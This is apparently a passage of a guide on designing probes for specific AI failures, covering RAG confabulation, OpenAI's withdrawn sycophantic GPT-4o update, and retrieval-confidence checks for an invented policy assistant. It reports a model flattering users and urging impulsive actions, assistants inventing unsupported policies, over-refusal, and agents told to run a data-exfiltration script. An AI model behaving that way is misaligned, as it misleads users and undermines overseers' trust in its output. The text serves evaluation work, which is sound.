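# How to build and validate tests for specific AI failure modes

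## What a failure-mode probe measures and why overall scores miss it

An evaluation of an AI system consists of a set of inputs and a rule for scoring what the system does with them. Most published evaluations measure how well a system handles a broad subject, such as mathematics, coding or medicine. A failure-mode probe measures how often a system repeats one particular failure already observed in it, under the conditions where that failure tends to occur. A typical probe would count how often a document assistant invents an answer when its search returns the wrong pages.

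Broad evaluations can look good while a specific failure gets worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### Aggregate scores

An aggregate score, such as overall accuracy on an exam or a mean rating from 1 to 5, is one number that averages performance over many kinds of question or quality. To make one, a developer or testing firm picks a set of tests, runs the model on each, puts the results on a common scale and takes a (usually weighted) mean. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example for language models, the firm's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

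A mean score hides how much a model's results vary between categories. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of these results lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, the mean of 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score, but a laboratory that wanted help with science would much prefer that model.

Category scores help with this, but they can still miss a failure that occurs in only one situation. Suppose 20 questions in a test of 1,000 put the model in that situation, and a new version gets all 20 wrong where the old one got 10 wrong. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, and 10 more correct answers elsewhere in the test would cancel the drop. If no question creates the situation, the failure doesn't affect the score.

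### Answers from documents

Most systems that answer from a collection of documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts the documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a question arrives, a search step scores each passage on how well it matches the question and picks the top few. The system then puts those passages into the model's input along with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the model writes the reply. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that RAG does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and that it makes refusal safer when the evidence is absent.

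The retrieved text is the set of passages that the search step returns for a question. It is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. Retrieval confidence is any number from the search step that is meant to measure how well the text matches the question. High confidence doesn't guarantee that the text is sufficient. For example, a page on resetting one printer will closely match a question about resetting a different printer but won't answer it.

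A model given too little text to answer a question may decline, or it may write a specific answer anyway. The second outcome is usually called "hallucination", a term with no settled meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace its history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it covered anything the source did not support, even if true. It is now used loosely for anything false. In their test case, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open question answering might not, because it is true.

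"Confabulation" also has more than one meaning. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, applies it to false content that a system presents confidently, and also to output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier output. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) uses it much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others.

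*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses this. It counts an error as a confabulation only if no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer, which would exclude the sotorasib case. Two published confabulation rates may therefore cover quite different errors. The group also audited conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so.

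Here, an unsupported answer is a specific answer that the retrieved text does not support, whether or not it is true. A confabulation is an unsupported answer that is false and that the system states as fact. A grader can check whether an answer is supported by reading the retrieved text, but needs an independent record of the right answer to check whether it is false.

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or reports that the search found nothing relevant. Abstaining when the retrieved text does answer the question is over-refusal, which is also a failure. It isn't always clear which replies count as abstentions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a research survey, includes partial abstentions, in which the model says it can't answer and then suggests a possible answer. The grading instructions in Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that a model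 should not answer directly, also count replies that point out a problem with the question.

A good deal hangs on where the line goes. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two small open models in about ten paraphrases each, and classed 36% of the wrongly answered questions as confabulations. They then added one more instruction to the set of test conditions, telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of confabulations fell to 4%, and the share on which the models expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The original wrong answers were the same in both counts, so a plain error rate could not register the difference. (Many tests also give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a system that always guesses can outscore one that abstains.)

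### The four parts of a probe

A failure-mode probe has four parts: a named failure, a condition, a set of test questions and a rule for grading.

The failure's name has to be narrow enough that two people reading the same reply would agree on whether the failure occurred. "Unhelpful" is too broad, but "states a specific figure that the retrieved text does not contain" might be narrow enough. The condition is the circumstance under which the failure counts, such as high retrieval confidence with insufficient text. The test questions have to create that circumstance repeatedly, with enough variety that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrasing. The grading rule classifies each reply as a yes or a no, and it must specify in advance how to grade awkward cases such as a hedged guess.

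A failure-mode probe gives the system's failure rate on questions that meet the probe's condition. Construct validity is the separate question of whether that rate measures the failure it is named after.

In interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, a "probe" is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) and *Detection Without Correction* (2026) both concern probes of this kind, built to detect hallucination. A failure-mode probe examines what the system writes, so it needs no access to the model's activations.

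### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy in a chatbot means telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gives the fullest first-hand account of how it got into ChatGPT. The company published it on May 2, 2025, a week after releasing the affected version.

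OpenAI updates a model by training it further, first on a broad set of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and whether users like them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately before combining them. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to giving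 too much weight to short-term feedback.

The candidate then went through the usual review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Staff also talked to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by live users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and product use.

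The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel specifically to discuss the update's sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts.

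OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers had no score to support them. It was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The obstacle was hardly technical, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The public release note, as BGR quoted it, mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users soon complained of absurd flattery. The Times reported that when someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI lists worse effects, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives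 before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, consider an opt-in "alpha" phase for willing users, and publish the known limitations of each update.

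### What a sycophancy probe would have had to measure

Besides being diluted in an average, the failure may well have raised the A/B test's scores. The test counted thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and a chatbot that agrees with people tends to do better on all three. If the failure did raise the scores, a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A probe would have needed a definition of the failure that did not depend on whether users were pleased. One possible definition is "endorses a claim or plan that the model criticises when a neutral party presents it". The condition would be that the user has made clear which answer they want, for instance by showing pride in the plan or anger at a relative. The questions would present many claims and plans under that condition, and the grading rule would have to separate endorsement from warmth, since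 a kind reply can still tell someone not to open a café. OpenAI would then have run the probe on both the outgoing version and the candidate, and compared how often each failed. This probe would still miss some of what went wrong, because fuelling anger is a different failure from praising a bad plan and would need its own definition and questions.

OpenAI later published results from a similar test. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a sycophantic reply. On a scale where lower is better, GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052. In early measurements on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The comparison used the most recent version of GPT‑4o, not the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn months before, so the figures don't show how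 that update would have scored. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that by October 2025 the company was adding evaluation sets for other named behaviours, including emotional reliance.

A sycophancy probe might have stopped the release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a developer's commentary on the affair, thought the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, and a measured rate is harder to overrule than a feeling. But at the time OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also note that the version OpenAI went back to was among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called too sycophantic, so the candidate's rate might have been only somewhat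 higher than an already bad baseline.

The example from here on is an invented assistant that uses RAG to answer staff questions from a company's policy documents. It fails by stating a policy that isn't in the retrieved text when the search step has reported a good match.

The builder first finds the failure in transcripts and defines it, then chooses the condition and a way to measure the failure. Next, the builder writes the test questions, grades the answers and computes the rate. The builder then checks that the probe measures the failure it names, and after that, that its results agree with what the system does in real use. The rate is worth reading alongside an aggregate score only after the probe passes both checks.

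## Finding the failure in transcripts and defining it

Error analysis means reading records of what a system did, noting what went wrong in each, and sorting the notes into types of failure. For the policy assistant, a useful transcript includes the question, the passages the search step returned, their match scores, the model's instructions and the reply. Without the passages, a reader can't tell an invented policy from a real one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists missing context as the most common obstacle to this kind of work, so it helps to check what the logs contain before reading them.

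### Reading and counting

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Someone who knows the subject, here perhaps a person from HR, reads at least 30 transcripts, writes free-form notes on what went wrong, groups similar notes into failure types, and counts each type. A language model can search the remaining transcripts for likely instances, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader stops when new transcripts no longer reveal new types or change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest collecting about 100 varied transcripts, or generating synthetic ones if the system has no users yet.

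Husain and Shankar recommend that beginners note the first failure in each transcript, because early errors tend to cause later ones. In a RAG system, this rule can hide the failure that matters. If the search step returns the wrong page and the model then invents a policy, the first failure is the search. But the model could have declined to answer, so the invention is a separate failure that needs its own fix. Husain and Shankar also allow readers to tag every independent failure, and for the policy assistant it makes sense to note the search and the reply separately.

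The choice of transcripts affects what the counts mean. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes random sampling from strategic sampling, in which the reader picks transcripts by features such as their score or an error message. Strategic sampling turns up more failures per hour of reading, but only a random sample shows how common each failure is. However, a random sample can miss rare failures. If a failure affects 1% of replies, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples (0.99^100), so a builder worried about a rare and serious failure needs to search for it deliberately.

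Suppose the builder reads 100 random transcripts from the policy assistant (all figures for this assistant are illustrative). For 22 of the questions, the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer. The assistant abstains on 8 of those and states a policy anyway on the other 14. When the text is sufficient, the assistant over-refuses 6 times, leaves out an exception 9 times and ignores the company's reply format 17 times.

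### Choosing a failure, or deciding against a probe

Formatting is the most frequent problem here, but it does little harm, and one more line in the model's instructions may fix it. An invented policy could lead an employee to book a hotel that the company won't pay for. The builder first tries telling the model to answer only from the passages and to say when they don't contain the answer. On a rerun of the 14 questions, 10 still fail. This failure is fairly common, can cost staff money and mostly persists after a simple fix, so it is worth building a probe for.

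Many failures don't need an automated evaluator. *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025), from the AI Evals FAQ, says that teams often find their model ignoring preferences that nobody wrote down, and advises fixing the prompt first. A few lines of code can check for a missing link or a malformed date. A language-model grader needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so the FAQ recommends one only for failures that persist and that the team will work on repeatedly.

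Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model, not in the model itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large evaluation of AI agents, reports that a major bug in the software running agents on one of its tests was discovered only after the runs had finished. If the policy assistant's transcripts showed the software cutting passages off halfway, the builder should fix the software and read a fresh sample before measuring anything.

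### Automated aids

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have automated parts of it. Categories generated by machine can match human ones at a coarse level. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a panel of four language models used such categories to label 117 agent transcripts that four software engineers had also labelled. The two sets of labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.725, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But these categories were broad areas of failure, and a probe needs a narrower category.

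Language models may also overcount. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model applied several labels more often than a human standard predicted. A researcher checked 60 positive passages per label and found that one recurring mistake was counting passages that discussed a criterion without applying it. Similarly, a model counting invented policies could wrongly count "I can't confirm that the limit is £120", which mentions a limit without asserting it.

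*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2026) starts from the wrong answers in a finished benchmark run. For each one, the ErrorMap program gives a language model the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and labels the first major error. Further model calls group the labels into categories. Running ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed set of 17 categories. The largest category was leaving out something the question required (15.6% of errors), followed by misreading the specification (11.5%). Factual errors made up 5.7%.

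A second model accepted 91% of the individual diagnoses, but the labels were less stable than that figure suggests. When the researchers reworded the prompt and compared 100 examples by hand, a quarter of the new labels were for a different error. A rerun with a smaller model and half the sample recovered eight of the ten most common categories but had no counterpart to "factual error". A more basic problem for the policy assistant is that ErrorMap examines only answers that a benchmark has marked wrong, so it would miss a lucky guess that no passage supports.

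Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, generate new questions and search for ones that a model gets wrong. The search begins with questions from an existing benchmark that the model has already failed, and grows a tree from them. At each step the program either moves to a fresh topic or makes a small change to an earlier question, such as swapping a name. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes the new question and works out the correct answer. To decide where to branch next, the program scores each earlier question:

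E/N + β√(log M / N)

N is the number of new questions the search has generated from this question so far, E is the number of those that the tested model got wrong, and M is the number generated so far from the parent question. E/N is high where the model often fails, and the square root is high where little has been explored. The constant β sets the balance between them. The program then groups the failures by a description of the error. A language model compares each group's failures with similar questions that the tested model got right, then describes the group.

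Huang and colleagues ran 100 of these steps from each of five benchmarks on each of 12 models. For the four models they compared in detail, failures from the benchmarks formed 2 to 6 groups, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 to 19. Depending on the model, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no group. The error rates, which reached 90% for one model, are a poor guide to ordinary use because the search looks for failures. A builder could seed ProbeLLM with policy questions, but it checks only whether an answer matches a reference, so it would pass an unsupported reply that happened to be right.

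*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which models fail them, on the idea that questions with the same pattern of failures expose the same weakness. Saban ran 2,664 questions from six benchmarks against 18 models and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model got wrong. He sorted these into 25 groups, based mostly on which models passed or failed each question and slightly on the question's meaning. Saban then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small set of questions to estimate how the groups ranked by how badly the missing model did on them. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated ranking matched the true one with a Kendall's tau of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions. With 500 questions, three other ways of choosing questions did better than spreading them across the groups.

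A row of passes and fails doesn't record what any reply said. One model may fail a question by inventing an answer and another by refusing, and FailureScope would treat the two failures alike. Saban also describes a case where the pass marks were wrong. In 630 further transcripts, agents received instructions to run a script that would send data out of a test environment. For one family of attacks, a language-model grader reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, yet the environment recorded no network commands. The transcripts showed that the agents had described the script, or written it as pseudocode, without running it.

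### Unsupported or false

Staff complain that the policy assistant "makes things up". Before counting how often this happens, the builder has to decide what to check replies against. Liu and colleagues argue that any test for hallucination should state its reference source, how much of that source the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For the policy assistant, the reference could be the retrieved text or the company's current policy, and a reply that matches one may contradict the other.

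Suppose an employee asks for the nightly hotel limit on trips abroad, which is currently £180.

| | True under current policy | False under current policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the retrieved text** | The search finds the current page on foreign travel, and the assistant answers £180. | The search finds an outdated page on foreign travel, and the assistant repeats its limit of £150. |
| **Unsupported by the retrieved text** | The search finds only the page on domestic travel, and the assistant answers £180. | The search finds only the page on domestic travel, where the limit is £120, and the assistant answers £120. |

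The £150 answer is false, but the error comes from the document collection, and a more careful model would probably repeat it. The unsupported £180 answer is right either by luck or because the model learned in training what such limits usually are. The £120 answer is a confabulation if the assistant states it as fact. Defining the failure as "states a figure that the retrieved text does not contain" would miss this answer, because the text does contain £120, as the limit for a different kind of trip.

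In the sample of 100 transcripts, the assistant gave 14 unsupported answers. The builder checks them against current policy and finds that 5 are true and 9 are false. The assistant hedged in 2 of the false answers, which leaves 7 confabulations. Of the 22 questions with insufficient text, the assistant gave unsupported answers to 64% and confabulated on 32%.

These rates can change independently. A newer model that is better at guessing typical hotel limits would confabulate less without relying more on its documents. If the company changed its limit, some lucky guesses would become confabulations even though the assistant had not changed.

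Builders can count unsupported answers to check whether the assistant keeps to its documents, for instance when comparing two versions before release. Counting confabulations is better for estimating the harm to staff, such as how many people will file an expense claim that finance rejects. That count needs an answer key, which won't settle every case. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country, and adds that two million people live there. Both claims are unsupported. The first is also false, because the retrieved page says that Freedonia has no real capital. Nothing settles the population, so they mark that claim as unknown and don't treat it as a hallucination.

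The probe for the policy assistant counts unsupported answers. The grader also records whether each one was true and whether the assistant hedged, so the builder can count confabulations from the same replies.

### The definition for the policy assistant

The failure is a reply that answers the question with a specific detail of company policy when the retrieved text neither states nor implies that detail. A specific detail is something an employee could act on, such as an amount, a deadline, an entitlement or a required approval.

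The unit is the whole reply, so a reply with three unsupported claims counts once. If 100 replies make five claims each, and 20 of those replies include one unsupported claim, the rate is 20% by reply and 4% by claim. The rate by reply is more useful here because an employee asks one question and acts on one reply. For a system that writes long reports, counting by claim would better distinguish good versions from bad ones, since nearly every report might contain some unsupported claim.

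The condition is that the search step returns a strong match, above a threshold the builder sets in advance, but the retrieved text is insufficient. Some of the 22 cases in the sample had weak matches, so the 64% is only a rough guide to what the probe will find. The condition also excludes the £150 case, because the outdated page does contain an answer, so outdated documents would need a separate probe.

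The builder excludes replies cut short by a software fault and requests that don't ask about policy, such as help with wording an email. These count neither as failures nor toward the total used to calculate the failure rate. A reply can state general knowledge (Lisbon is in Portugal) or repeat facts from the employee's question without support from the documents.

The remaining replies are borderline. In each row below, the employee has asked for the limit on hotels abroad, and the search has found the page on domestic travel, which gives a limit of £120. The page also says that staff can claim for hotels abroad, but gives no limit for them.

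| Reply | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It's probably about £150." | Failure, tagged as hedged | An employee may still book on the strength of it. |
| "You can claim for hotels abroad, up to £150 a night." | Failure | The text supports the first half, but the employee asked about the second. |
| "I couldn't find the limit for trips abroad, but it's normally £150." | Failure, tagged as a partial abstention | The reply still supplies a figure to use. |
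| "There is no limit for trips abroad." | Failure | A page that mentions no limit doesn't show that none exists. |
| "The pages I found don't give a limit for trips abroad." | Abstention | This describes the search result accurately. |
| "I couldn't find the limit for trips abroad. The domestic limit is £120." | Abstention | The text supports the figure, and the reply doesn't apply it to trips abroad. |

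An unsupported aside that doesn't answer the question, such as a claim about how quickly the finance team replies to emails, gets a tag but doesn't count as a failure.

The ruling on hedged answers is the most open to dispute. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and exclude the hedged one from their framework unless it gives a checkable probability. There is a fair case for this, since a model that hedges has done better than one that doesn't. But if hedged answers never counted, a model could pass the probe by adding "probably" to every invented claim. Tagging hedged answers lets the builder report the rate both with and without them.

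A definition written by one person may contain gaps that only a second reader will notice. Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert for the early reading, which is quick and keeps the notes consistent. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures reported by users of open-source models, offers a better method for testing the definition. Its annotators first labelled a pilot set of 50 reports and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on how to apply the categories. Two people then independently labelled each of the 705 reports.

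The policy assistant's builder can do the same on a smaller scale, with a colleague and a few dozen transcripts that neither has seen. Each disagreement either falls under an existing ruling or needs a new one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends checking the finished rules by hand on transcripts that weren't used to write them. If the builder changes a ruling after the probe is in use, someone has to regrade the old replies before comparing the old rate with the new one.

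## Choosing and measuring the condition

The probe for the policy assistant counts failures only when the search step returns a strong match and the retrieved text is insufficient. The search software logs the strength of each match but not whether the text is sufficient, so a person or another model has to read the question and the passages and judge whether the passages contain an answer.

### What retrieval confidence measures

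In most RAG systems, the search step turns the question and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A passage's similarity score measures how closely its embedding points in the same direction as the question's. A passage that covers the same subject in similar words gets a high score even if it doesn't contain the answer. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that widely used RAG toolkits compare this score with a fixed cutoff to decide which passages the model receives.

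Many systems also produce other numbers that could serve as retrieval confidence.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can be high when the text is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score of the top passage | How close the passage is to the question in subject and wording | The page on domestic hotels closely resembles a question about hotels abroad. |
| Gap between the first and second scores | How far the best match stands out from the next | The collection has only one page about hotels, and it covers the wrong kind of trip. |
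| Reranker probability | A second model's estimate, from reading the question and passage together, that the passage is relevant | The domestic page is relevant, and the reranker learned to judge relevance. |
| Number of passages or citations returned | How many passages passed a cutoff, or how many sources the reply lists | Five pages about travel expenses can all omit the limit. |

Holdcroft and colleagues tested signals based on similarity scores with 11 search models on 28 datasets. They report AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, here successful and failed searches. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one successful and one failed search in which the successful one has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means the successful search always has the higher score, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the failed search has the higher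 score more often.

On datasets where the right passage can mostly be found by matching meaning, the top similarity score had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on the search model. On questions that need logical reasoning, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.61. The gap between the first and 25th scores did somewhat better on those questions, with AUROCs mostly between 0.60 and 0.65. Holdcroft and colleagues also gave a language model the top five passages for each of 1,384 reasoning questions. The model answered 63.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the 10% with the highest top scores and 74.1% of the 10% with the largest gaps.

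The AUROC figures are an imperfect guide to sufficiency because Holdcroft and colleagues counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant passage. Such a search can still fail to return the answer.

A gap can also be misleadingly small. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the first and second passages and treats a small one as a sign of ambiguous retrieval. But if the company's collection holds two near-identical copies of the right page, the gap will be tiny even though either copy answers the question.

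The number of passages depends heavily on how the system or test works. If a search step always returns five passages, the count is always five. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found that on one dataset the passage count alone picked out the sufficient text 89% of the time, because the sufficient sets tended to be larger. On datasets with fixed-size sets, the count did no better than chance.

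For a probe, the best choice is usually the number that the system or its users act on. The policy assistant shows staff a "strong match" label based on the similarity score, so its probe uses that score. The builder needs to know what happens when the score is high, even if the gap predicts sufficiency better. A builder who wanted the assistant to abstain automatically after a bad search would instead use whichever number best predicts sufficiency.

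### When relevant text is insufficient

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage names CERN. Another is relevant, explaining what a 404 error is and listing its common causes, but doesn't mention a laboratory.

Some answers need several facts. Chen and colleagues use the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another gives his year of birth, so the passages are sufficient only together. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, both passages are still on topic, but the birth year is missing. *SURE-RAG* (2026) therefore treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. Similarity scoring rates each passage separately, so it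 can't detect that the set lacks a necessary fact.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some answer would be plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a labeller doesn't need an answer key. Under this definition, the outdated page that gives a £150 hotel limit is sufficient, so the probe excludes it as planned.

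Joren and colleagues also allow a reader to combine facts from different passages, but not to add a link that the text leaves out. For example, if the text says that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader can't infer that Bob was born there. They count inconclusive or contradictory text as insufficient. For the policy assistant, two undated pages with different limits for the same trip would be insufficient unless something showed which one applied.

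This definition has only two labels, but some text answers only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of partly covered questions, describes another benchmark that grades evidence on five levels. The policy probe keeps two labels. If an employee asks whether staff can claim for hotels abroad and what the limit is, a page that answers only the first part is labelled insufficient.

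### Labelling sufficiency

Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater to label more than 1,400 questions and tested it against human labels. They labelled 115 question-and-text pairs from four standard question sets by hand. To make the cases hard, they included related passages that named the right people or places without giving the answer.

The best rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. It was instructed to list the smaller questions the answer depended on, work through each one using the text, and then label the text as sufficient or insufficient. It matched the human label in 93.0% of cases with one worked example in the prompt, and in 87.0% without it. Just checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched the human label in 80.9% of cases.

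Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, and the results suggest that newer raters still need checking. They used pairs of closely related cases in which one text was sufficient and the other wasn't. Depending on the dataset, the model gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, so it mislabeled one case in each of those pairs. These pairs are probably harder than most of what a policy assistant retrieves, but the near misses among them are what its probe is meant to find.

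The person or model labeling the policy assistant's passages should see them and the question but not the assistant's reply, because a fluent reply can make the passages seem to support it. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on the model reading them, so the builder can reuse the labels when the assistant gets a new model.

### Checking the score against the labels

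Before relying on the similarity score, the builder checks whether it separates sufficient text from insufficient text. The builder takes 200 questions that the probe won't use, runs the search step on them, labels the text and sorts the results into bands. (All figures for the assistant remain illustrative.)

| Similarity score | Questions | Sufficient text | Share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
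| 0.85 or above | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| 0.75 to 0.84 | 80 | 69 | 86% |
| 0.65 to 0.74 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Below 0.65 | 24 | 3 | 13% |

The share of texts that are sufficient rises with the score, and the largest jump is at 0.75, so the builder sets the threshold for high confidence there. Above it, 126 of 140 texts (90%) are sufficient, compared with 18 of 60 (30%) below it. If the share had been about the same in every band, the score would not have helped predict sufficiency, and the "strong match" label would have been misleading staff.

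A table that pools every topic can make a score look better than it is. Suppose travel questions score high and the travel pages are thorough, while pension questions score low and the pension pages are thin. The score will then appear to predict sufficiency even if it doesn't separate good searches from bad ones within either topic. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing only cases built from the same original example. The builder can make a separate table for each large topic.

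The builder should fix the threshold before seeing any failures. Suppose the probe later finds 70 questions with high confidence and insufficient text, and the assistant fails on 35 of them. Raising the threshold to 0.80 might leave 40 of those questions and 25 of the failures, which would raise the failure rate from 50% to 63%. Anyone who tried several thresholds and kept the most striking result would partly be reporting luck. Holdcroft and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on data kept apart from the final test, as the builder does here with the 200 questions. Search models score on different scales, so if the company replaces its search model, the builder has to remake the table.

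### The four cells

The builder now puts 1,000 new questions to the assistant, labels the retrieved text for each one and counts confabulations.

| | Sufficient text | Insufficient text | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 13 of 630 (2.1%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 48 of 700 (6.9%) |
| **Low confidence** | 3 of 90 (3.3%) | 42 of 210 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| **All questions** | 16 of 720 (2.2%) | 77 of 280 (27.5%) | 93 of 1,000 (9.3%) |

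The assistant confabulates on half of the 70 questions where confidence is high but the text is insufficient. The builder can see this only by splitting the results by both confidence and sufficiency. Splitting by confidence alone gives a confabulation rate of 6.9% when confidence is high and 15% when it is low, so staff would seem right to trust a strong match. But the 6.9% averages those 70 questions with 630 fairly safe ones. Splitting by sufficiency alone would also understate the problem, because it gives 27.5% for all insufficient text.

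Low confidence looks worse overall because 70% of low-confidence questions have insufficient text, compared with 10% of high-confidence questions. But among questions with insufficient text, the assistant does worse when confidence is high. This is plausibly because a page that almost answers the question contains a figure the model can wrongly use, such as the £120 domestic limit, while a page on an unrelated subject gives it little to use. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 comparison of small models that fits this explanation. In that comparison, telling a model to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

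The table shows confabulations, but the probe's main count is unsupported answers. In the worst cell, the assistant gave 50 unsupported answers, 35 of them confabulations, and abstained on the other 20 questions.

A small cell next to a large one is very sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose an automatic rater mislabels 7% of texts in each direction. It would label 44 of the 630 sufficient texts as insufficient and miss 5 of the 70 insufficient ones. The insufficient cell would then appear to hold 109 questions with about 33 confabulations, a rate of 31% instead of 50%.

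A cautious rater distorts the results even more. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports that its judge labeled 6.44% of insufficient texts sufficient, but 31.60% of sufficient texts insufficient. Those error rates are reasonable for a system that can search again, but in the table above they would lower the worst cell's rate to about 14%. A person should therefore check every case that the rater puts in this cell, plus a sample of the high-confidence cases that it labels sufficient.

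### Real systems on the same split

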